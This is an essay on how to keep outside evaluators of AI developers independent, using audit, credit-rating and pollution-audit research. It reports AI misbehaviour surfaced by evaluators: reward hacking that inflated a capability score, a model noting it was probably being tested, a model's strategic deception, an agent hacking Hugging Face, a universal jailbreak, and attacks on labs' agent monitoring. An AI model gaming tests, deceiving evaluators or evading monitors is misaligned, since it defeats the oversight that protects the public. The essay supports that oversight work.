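# Auditor independence in AI: how to arrange outside evaluation so that finding problems is rewarded

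## Outside evaluators of AI developers and what their independence means

Auditor independence is the freedom of an outside examiner to look for problems in an organisation and report them without that organisation's money, friendship or displeasure influencing the result. The idea comes from financial accounting, where companies have long hired outside firms to check their books. It has become an issue in artificial intelligence because developers, the companies that build the most capable models, increasingly let outsiders test those models and, more rarely, examine how the company manages risk. Some laws and agreements now call for such checks, but most so far have been voluntary, and the developer usually decides who does them and what they see.

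An evaluator is any outside person or body that does this work. An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer against stated criteria and signs a conclusion that others rely on. Few evaluators call themselves auditors. METR, an American nonprofit and the best-known evaluator, once wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety claims and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist.

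### What evaluators do

Outside evaluators most often run capability tests, which measure what a model can do. METR gives AI agents tasks and estimates each agent's "time horizon", the time a human needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given reliability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses METR's test of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, as an example. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

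A capability score partly reflects how hard the evaluator tried, so laziness can also push it down. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raised the computing budget in one of its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the top of the range.

In red-teaming, invited testers act as malicious users and try to get past a model's safeguards. UK AISI red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026 and, according to OpenAI, found a "universal jailbreak", a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The testers used OpenAI's own coding agent to build software that kept the attack pattern going over long exchanges.

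An audit of a company's practices examines how the company reasons and behaves. The closest example so far is outside review of a developer's own risk assessment. After Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026, METR reviewed two of its sections, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on the risks of automated research. In a similar review in 2025, METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count the 2025 review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. Three METR employees co-wrote their paper, so its judgment of METR's review is not fully independent.

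Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Capability tests and red-teaming produce new facts. Someone reviewing a risk report checks whether its conclusion follows from facts that mostly come from the company. He thinks the skills differ so much that it isn't obvious any one organisation should do both. The distinction also matters for independence, because an honest reviewer who works from the company's evidence can still be wrong if the company left something out.

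The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, lists three functions for outsiders: confirming a developer's results, testing its claims by other methods, and supplementation, which means adding expertise or staff when the developer runs short. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. An outsider in that role is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company, though a reader who sees only "external testing" in a model's documentation may not notice.

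### Who they are and where their money comes from

Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI probably has only a few hundred full-time employees, mostly in specialised nonprofits and government institutes.

METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and individuals, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. UK AISI is among its supporters. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. This free use of the companies' models is a gift in kind from the firms it assesses. An evaluator can hardly test a model without using it, however, and METR's dependence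 on the companies for access, which donors cannot buy for it, probably matters more than the gift.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It had raised a first round of venture investment led by the fund 50Y, and philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and part of its research. Apollo cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations as one reason for the change. It is also building tools for monitoring AI agents, and wants companies at the frontier of agent development or use among its first customers. Some of these may well be companies whose models it evaluates.

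Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, is funded mostly by grants and donations but also has paid relationships with organisations that work on AI, according to its *Support us* page. It built a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

Government institutes are publicly funded. The two most active are UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither needs fees from developers, but both have mostly relied on developers to give them access, and both answer to governments that have their own views about AI companies.

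Outside evaluators also include accounting and security firms. Some developers hire conventional auditors to certify their information security under standards such as SOC 2, which comes from the American accounting profession. Consultancies now test AI too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). These firms work under the usual commercial arrangement, in which the client chooses and pays them. This is called developer-pays when the client is the company being assessed.

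*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, to whoever ran them and whoever funded those evaluators. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 run by others. The same outside evaluators worked with multiple developers, and some were funded in part by the developers they were helping to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded the outside work, and the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

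These figures cover only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, and that Google DeepMind did not typically identify its own. Nobody can trace the funding of an unnamed evaluator. Undisclosed payments would hide some of the overlap between funders and assessed developers, and unmentioned outside tests would make the outside share of testing look smaller than it is. A count also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month's work. The study is good evidence that developers do most of the cited testing themselves, but weaker evidence of how often they pay the outsiders who do the rest.

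### Discovering a problem and reporting it

Money matters because of what it might do to the work, and accounting research has a compact way of stating what good work is. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. That joint probability is a product: the chance of discovering a problem, times the chance of reporting it once discovered. Take two auditors facing the same problem:

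- Auditor A: 0.9 chance of discovery × 0.4 chance of reporting = 0.36
- Auditor B: 0.6 chance of discovery × 0.9 chance of reporting = 0.54

A is much the better detective, and the public is still better off with B.

DeAngelo tied the discovery of problems to the auditor's competence and effort, and the reporting of them to independence from the client. In AI, the developer can also affect discovery, because it controls the evaluator's time and access. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, it had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for its predecessor, but in 41–51% of samples it also wrote that it was probably being tested. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial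 evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo did well on reporting, but it is uncertain how well its tests could discover problems, through no fault of its own.

Outsiders see only the problems that an evaluator both discovers and reports. A report with no findings (problems that the evaluator can support with evidence) looks the same whether the system was sound, the search was weak or the evaluator kept quiet. One of the few ways to tell these apart is a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit. Some arrangements improve either discovery or reporting but weaken the other. For example, giving evaluators a desk inside the company should help them discover more, but it may make them slower to report. The arrangements discussed below, including fees, contracts and penalties, therefore have to be judged on both discovery and reporting.

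### What threatens independence

Accountants' codes of ethics sort the dangers into a few types, and four of them carry over to AI with little change:

- Financial interest: the evaluator's income or wealth depends on the developer, or on what the evaluation concludes.
- Self-review: the evaluator judges work that it did itself or advised on.
- Familiarity: close or long acquaintance makes the evaluator too trusting, or too reluctant to criticise.
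- Client pressure: the developer can punish an unwelcome conclusion, for instance by withdrawing access or future business.

The crudest financial interest is a contingent fee, where the audit's conclusion determines whether or how much the auditor is paid. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR and seven other organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed minimum operating conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that these conditions cover contingent pay, model access and recusal.

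Arthur Andersen is a famous example of self-review: it audited Enron before the company's collapse in 2001 while also advising it. Brundage and colleagues put its fees at $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. The AI cases are similar but milder, and involve research more than consulting. METR prototyped the approach of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, on which many developers have built their safety policies, and it now reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert oversight. Apollo also knows where to look for problems because it has done this kind of work before.

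The same pilots have made familiarity the most topical threat to independence. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He says that when auditors get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, "the staffers become almost your friends". Auditors and staff also know each other outside the company's offices. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) reproduces the disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

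Client pressure needs no threats. Evaluators want to see the next model too, and that alone can give them a reason to stay silent.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the evaluator's judgement is free of these influences. Independence in appearance depends on what a reasonable, informed outsider would conclude from the visible circumstances. To test for independence in appearance, METR's conflict-of-interest policy has staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published them.

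An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so. METR investigated a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, there was no board seat to protect during the investigation. The appearance of independence still suffers, because readers can see the marriage and the board seat but can't inspect the investigator's state of mind.

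Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies METR's own test to the wider field and thinks the field fails it. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. A rule against taking developers' money, such as METR's, does not address these ties, because a donor can hold shares in a developer without working for one. But he offers no case in which a connection changed a finding, so his evidence bears much more on whether evaluators appear independent than on whether they are.

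The appearance of independence still matters in itself, because a correct report that nobody trusts will not change what a buyer, an insurer or a regulator does. But AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluate models. A rule that excluded everyone with a past employer, a friend or a donor in the industry would greatly reduce a workforce of a few hundred, and evaluators would be less likely to find problems.

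As for independence in fact, evaluators with close ties to developers do sometimes publish results that developers would rather not read. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and METR published accounts of them. Apollo Research reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The public record cannot show how often evaluators decided against publishing unwelcome results.

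## Why an evaluator may stay silent about a problem

Failing to look for a problem and failing to report one have different incentives behind them, as a small model of an evaluator on a flat fee makes clear. The developer pays the same fee whatever the evaluator does, so the fee drops out of the comparison and these quantities remain:

- V: the value to the evaluator of future work with the developer
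- d: the added chance of losing that work by reporting a problem
- q: the chance that a missed problem surfaces later
- L: the evaluator's loss if the problem surfaces and the evaluator had concealed it
- L0: the smaller loss if the problem surfaces and the evaluator never looked
- c: the cost of searching
- b: a discovery bonus, meaning extra pay for a confirmed finding

An evaluator that is "not looking" still runs the tests it agreed to run, but doesn't follow up on odd results that might point to a problem. L0 is smaller than L because outsiders forgive a weak search more easily than a cover-up.

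The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let V = $4m, q = 0.1, L = $5m, L0 = $1m, c = $0.2m and b = 0, and suppose a problem is certainly present.

| Choice | Expected cost | If d = 0.25 | If d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | q × L0 | $0.1m | $0.1m |
| Finding and hiding | c + q × L | $0.7m | $0.7m |
| Finding and reporting | c + d × V − b | $1.2m | $0.2m |

With d = 0.25, an evaluator that cares only about money doesn't look for the problem. If it came across the problem anyway, it would hide it, because it would expect to lose $0.5m by hiding the problem and $1m by reporting it.

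Suppose a contract or law ensures that reporting no longer puts any of the evaluator's future work at risk, so d falls to zero. An evaluator that already knows about the problem will report it. But one that doesn't know would still have to spend $0.2m on the search to avoid an expected loss of $0.1m. It is still better off not looking unless the bonus exceeds $0.1m.

The evaluator doesn't know in advance whether there is a problem to find. It pays for every search but collects the bonus only when a search succeeds. If one audit in five has a problem, not looking costs $0.02m on average, while searching costs $0.2m minus a fifth of the bonus, so the bonus has to exceed $0.9m to make searching worthwhile. Without the protection for reporting, it would have to exceed $1.9m. In general, if p is the chance that a problem is present, searching and reporting beats not looking when b > dV + c/p −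 qL0.

So removing the penalty for reporting does not by itself give an evaluator a reason to search. Neither does raising L, the penalty for concealment, because an evaluator can avoid it by never learning anything it would have to conceal. Better detection of missed problems helps, but its effect is limited. In the one-in-five case, even if every missed problem surfaced, the evaluator would only break even by searching. Without a bonus or better detection, searching would be profitable only if L0 exceeded $10m, which would mean using inspection and liability to hold auditors responsible for what they should have found.

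The model leaves out motives other than money. Many people probably join a nonprofit evaluator because they want to find problems, and this motivates them as a bonus would, at no expense to anyone. Some developers also want problems found, at least before release, and may give more work to the evaluator that finds the most. In that case d is negative. The model describes a pressure on evaluators, but how far they give in to it has to be determined empirically.

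### What the evaluator stands to lose

Accounting research offers an explanation of why keeping a client is worth so much. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises a second 1981 paper by Linda DeAngelo, in which she assumed that an auditor's costs fall as it gets to know a client. When a client changes auditors, competing firms bid the first fee below the first year's cost, a practice called low-balling, because the winner expects to earn the money back later.

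Suppose that a first audit costs $1m and later ones $0.7m. An auditor might bid $0.7m for the first year and charge $0.8m a year for the next three. It can charge more than its costs in those later years without losing the work because a rival would have to cover the start-up cost. Ignoring interest, the auditor breaks even after four years, but if the client leaves after the first, it loses $0.3m. DeAngelo called the later surpluses client-specific quasi-rents, and the threat of losing them gives the client bargaining power over its auditor.

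Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Such a curve seems more plausible in AI evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that when evaluators are replaced regularly, each new one has to learn the developer's own systems. An evaluator that has built its tools around one company's infrastructure has made the kind of investment DeAngelo described, even if no one bid for the work.

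Consulting for the same client adds to V. Researchers disagree about whether it damages audits. Falaschetti, Brown and Orlando report stronger evidence than earlier studies did that dependence on consulting fees causes problems.

For many AI evaluators, V is mostly access to unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe developers' models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A rule against taking developer money, such as METR's, therefore removes only part of V, which may be the smaller part for an evaluator that exists to study the newest models.

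Legal threats also give evaluators a reason not to report a problem, whether or not reporting it would affect their future work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that legal risk, actual or perceived, can push evaluators to narrow their testing and soften their conclusions. Narrower testing can make them less likely to find problems in the first place.

### Client shopping

A developer that can choose a different evaluator doesn't have to put pressure on the one it has. Client shopping means approaching several auditors, together or in turn, and keeping the one with the most favourable view. The best-developed theory of client shopping is about credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that a bond or similar investment will default. Issuers, the companies selling the investments, typically paid an agency only if it issued the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they could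 see a disappointing rating, decline to buy it and go to another agency. A president of Moody's, one of the three big agencies, acknowledged that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

Ratings shopping can mislead the public even when every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, each agency makes an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer picks among the forecasts. Suppose an asset is worth 100 and honest estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of three estimates will average about 108. If the asset is simple and the standard deviation is only 2, the highest of three will average under 102. Skreta and Veldkamp argued that inflated ratings appeared because assets had become more complex, which made honest raters disagree more and shopping more rewarding. Payment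 by issuers could not explain the timing on its own, since issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s.

Honest evaluators of AI can also disagree widely. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, fell by more than half when reward hacking no longer counted as success. If two careful evaluators differed on whether to count it, a developer that could choose between them could get the result it preferred without hiring a dishonest evaluator.

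AI developers can also test several variants of a model and publish only the best score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Here the developer varies the model rather than the evaluator, but someone who sees only the best score is misled in much the same way.

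Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add agencies that can lie. Their game goes as follows:

1. The agency posts a fee.
2. It receives a private signal about whether the investment is good or bad. The signal is right more often than not. The agency then writes a good or a bad report.
3. The issuer reads the report and decides whether to buy and publish it.
4. Investors decide how much to buy. Some are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take a published rating at face value.
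5. The investment pays off or defaults. If it defaults and the agency had lied, investors ignore that agency from then on.

No issuer buys a bad report, so a rating agency with unfavorable evidence can earn its fee only by lying. Competition doesn't help much. A second agency could add information, but it also lets the issuer try again for a good rating and discard the bad one. The public is better off with one truthful agency than with two, though two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

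The evidence that Bolton and colleagues review only partly fits the theory. Becker and Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings rose as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, though these bonds offer little room for ratings shopping. If shopping matters, investments with a single published rating should do worse than those with several, because the missing ratings were probably bad. Two studies of structured finance found more downgrades among investments with a single rating. A third study, of a different type of product, found no evidence that investments with several ratings defaulted less.

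Bolton and colleagues also examined a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three big rating agencies, under which issuers pay upfront for the initial analysis, whatever it concludes. In their model, this ends the incentive to inflate ratings. Issuers can still shop for ratings, though, because they can keep a bad one from being published. To prevent this, the agencies would also have to publish every rating that an issuer pays for.

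If accuracy costs money and a rating agency chooses how much to spend after it has its fee, it will spend nothing. Its ratings will then be no better than chance, and an issuer that foresees this won't hire it. Like an evaluator paid a flat fee, the agency has no reason to lie but also no reason to search for problems. Bolton and colleagues concluded that upfront fees need outside oversight of the agencies' methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators avoid outcome-contingent payments from the developers they assess. This is sensible because, like upfront fees, it removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't give evaluators an incentive to search.

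### What reputation can repair

Evaluators and rating agencies often answer such worries by pointing to their reputation. In the flat-fee model, reputation is part of L and L0, because an evaluator whose failure is discovered loses the trust that brings it work.

DeAngelo argued that larger audit firms supply better audits because their other clients serve as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Suppose that reporting a problem would cost an auditor $1m in expected future work, that a concealed problem has a 10% chance of surfacing, and that exposure would drive away half of the auditor's other clients, each worth $4m. An auditor with one other client expects to lose $0.2m by hiding the problem, so it stays silent. With ten other clients, the expected loss rises to $2m, so the auditor reports the problem.

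Simunic and Stein found the connection between the size of this bond and the chance of discovering a problem "very vague", and their criticism seems right. A large bond gives an auditor a strong reason not to get caught lying, but it gives the auditor a reason to search for problems only if clients also leave auditors that honestly missed something. The bond is also small in AI, because few companies build frontier models and an evaluator can't spread its risk over hundreds of clients. The other developers might not leave a lenient evaluator unless they need its reports to convince a regulator, an insurer or a customer.

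Bolton and colleagues show when reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. An agency with a bad signal about an investment inflates its rating if the fee exceeds the value of the agency's future business multiplied by the chance, given that signal, that the investment will default. If the signal is right 80% of the time, a bad investment defaults half the time and future business is worth $5m, the threshold is 0.8 × 0.5 × $5m = $2m. In a boom, when bad investments might default only 10% of the time, it drops to $0.4m. More investors are also likely to be trusting in a boom, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer, so reputation is weakest when the public relies most on ratings.

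For AI, this suggests that reputation protects the public unevenly. If an evaluator misses a jailbreak in a popular chatbot, users may find it within days. But if it misses a tendency to sabotage research inside the developer's offices, outsiders may never learn of it, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone does. An evaluator with limited time and concern for its reputation would focus on the first kind of problem, even if the second is more dangerous. A back-check would raise q for problems that rarely surface on their own.

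For reputation to discipline auditors, they must also have profits to lose. In a model by the economists McLennan and Park, it disciplines them only while barriers to entry protect what reputable firms earn. The economists warn that the growth of the largest accounting firms could make this mechanism collapse, and that reforms to strengthen independence may only postpone the collapse. Making it easy for new AI evaluators to set up would relieve a shortage of staff but could also leave each evaluator with less to lose. Rothenberg notes that researchers have suggested reputation is the main motive for good work in countries where auditors face almost no legal liability.

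### Honest auditors who drift towards the client's view

An evaluator may also stay silent because a conflict of interest has kept it from seeing the problem. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study how people make decisions, have long argued that most conflicts of interest work this way. On their view, typical auditors who look at an ambiguous case sincerely come to share the client's reading of it and see no problem to report, rather than finding a problem, weighing the costs and hiding it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

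Such an auditor doesn't think there is anything to conceal, so they never reach the model's choice between hiding and reporting. A heavier penalty for concealment therefore has little effect.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on whether a conflict of interest biases judgment. In the first, 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the others that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in it. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). When the auditors worked out the right figures themselves, those hired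 by the company again favored it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A gap of eight percentage points is large given that the questionnaires differed by only a few words and no real client, fee or career was at stake. The participants also had reason to guard against bias, because their firm had recently hired them all from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But part of the gap may reflect a different idea of the job, since someone advising an investor might reasonably be stricter than an external auditor. The auditors "hired" by the company also still rejected its accounting in 71% of cases, though the researchers had designed the cases to push the limits of acceptable practice.

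The second experiment tested whether people can put a bias aside when paid to. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public, average age 24, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same material about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on its value. Then each agent gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and were offered an extra $3 for coming within $3m of an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14m.

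Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6m on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8m. The agents knew that their role had influenced their valuations, but not by how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.89m, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13m.

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some agents received a flat $9, others received a share in their client's result, and a third group received a small fee plus up to $10 in "future business" that the client could award at will. The last arrangement resembles V, and it changed what agents told their clients. Only 17% of that group endorsed the client's own valuation without changes, compared with about half in the other groups, and most of those who suggested changes urged the client to be more extreme. But pay had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, which favoured the client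 even among agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from their client's success.

In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9 and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some only exchanged papers, and some chatted for a few minutes first. The private valuations diverged again, $16.5m against $11.3m. Closeness made no significant difference, though agents who never met their client were less biased on average (p = 0.11). When agents could bet that they were within $1.5m of the experts, 57% took the bet, though only 25% were that close.

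### Doubts about the psychological account

The experiments give stronger evidence that advocacy distorts judgement than that fees do. In the second and third experiments, the agents spent the first part of the session as advocates, a role auditors are not supposed to take. The closest case in AI is an evaluator that helps a developer design a safeguard, or argue that it works, and later assesses it. The first experiment, which found a much smaller effect, is the relevant one for an evaluator that has only tested the model.

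Pay and acquaintance may still bias evaluators, even though neither showed an effect in these experiments. Each experiment had 56 agents spread over six conditions, too few to detect a moderate difference, and a possible $10 or a short chat is very different from a contract that an organisation needs to survive or a friendship of several years. Moore and colleagues had predicted that larger financial interests and closer relationships would increase the bias, but the results supported neither prediction.

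They also note that nobody in the experiments risked punishment for fraud, which may be the most serious gap. King, and separately Antle and colleagues, have argued that lawsuits and outside accountability push real auditors back towards accuracy. Moore and colleagues reply that a client's displeasure is immediate and certain while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely, so they see no reason to expect the two to balance. That reply seems fair, but the experiments didn't test it. Another objection is that agents may have wanted their private figures to match what they had already said in public, in which case their beliefs might have been more accurate than their answers.

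Some professionals also knowingly go along with a problem. In April 2007 a credit rating analyst wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The analyst had not convinced themselves that the product was good.

There is almost no direct evidence on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements. Brundage and colleagues warn of both conscious and unconscious bias when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess, but the precedent they give comes from financial auditing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which covers private bodies that a state would license or designate to assess AI developers, lists this effect among the questions that still need research. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* includes a simulation of evaluators captured by commercial interests.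 Market concentration rose when simple rules drove the simulated actors and fell when language models did, but the first result could easily be chance and the second rests on two runs.

Still, the conditions under which the bias should appear are common in AI evaluation. Accounting has detailed rules, and the auditors in the first experiment diverged where those rules didn't settle the answer. AI evaluators have few settled standards for deciding whether an odd transcript shows deception or confusion, or whether a model's awareness of being tested invalidates a result. The developer's staff, who know the model best, will often have a reassuring explanation, and it will often be correct.

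### Why disclosing a conflict may not cure it

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *Key Institutional Considerations* holds that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Unlike recusal, disclosure leaves the conflicted person in place, so readers have to correct for any bias themselves.

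The reader lacks the information to do this. If the evaluator consciously shaded its conclusions, it won't disclose by how much. If the bias was unconscious, the evaluator can't say how large it was, just as the agents in the second experiment couldn't when the researchers asked them directly. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a summary of the research, stresses that a person who gains from a recommendation can honestly but wrongly believe that it was objective. Such a person can accurately disclose their financial ties and still sincerely say that the ties made no difference.

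A reader who takes a conflict-of-interest disclosure seriously still can't recover a finding that the evaluator left out. Suppose that one system in five has a serious problem. If an auditor that finds and reports 54% of such problems issues a clean report, the chance that the system has one is still about 10%. If the auditor never reports problems, the chance stays at 20%, as it was before the audit. Disclosing who paid the auditor doesn't tell the reader which kind of auditor wrote the report. Similarly, the sophisticated investors in *The Credit Ratings Game* fully understand the rating agency's conflict of interest, but they learn nothing about the investment when the agency inflates its ratings.

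Disclosing a conflict of interest may also change how the evaluator behaves. Some evaluators may become more careful because they expect scrutiny, while others may feel less obliged to restrain themselves once they have warned everyone. Cain's dissertation on conflicts of interest examines disclosure's many shortcomings, the psychology behind them and the kinds of organisation that might reduce or worsen them.

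Disclosing conflicts of interest is still useful. In the ratings model, issuers gain from inflated ratings because some investors trust them, so a disclosure that made those investors warier would reduce the gain. Disclosure would also help a buyer or regulator choose a different evaluator, if another is available and the developer doesn't make the choice. But a reader deciding how much to trust a clean report would learn more from how many problems the evaluator has reported before and how many a back-check later found it had missed.

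## Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't stop the developer from hiring and dropping its evaluator. A more direct remedy is to have someone else choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of this remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment is probably still the best evidence on what happens when a company can no longer pick its auditor.

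### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the old system, the factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Each audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

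Even so, auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and factories that stayed under the old system paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since an auditor who has already agreed to report a clean factory has no reason to take them. They were therefore failing to find problems as well as to report them.

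The study covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 of them moved to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use it.
2. Central payment at a fixed fee: the auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, whatever it reported. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
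3. Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

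In the flat-fee model, assigning auditors to factories brings d close to zero, because a factory can't drop an auditor over an unwelcome reading. Back-checks raise q, the chance that a missed problem surfaces. Paying auditors for accuracy works somewhat like b, the discovery bonus, but it rewards readings that match the back-check rather than readings that show a violation, so auditors have no reason to exaggerate.

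Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings across all pollutants were within the limit, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of their particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

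The improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining the new system. Some firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This is strong evidence that incentives can change the behaviour of auditors, at least those who knowingly make up numbers. It is weaker evidence about auditors who sincerely drift towards the client's view, because particle readings leave little room for sincere disagreement.

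About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the difference was in water pollutants, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

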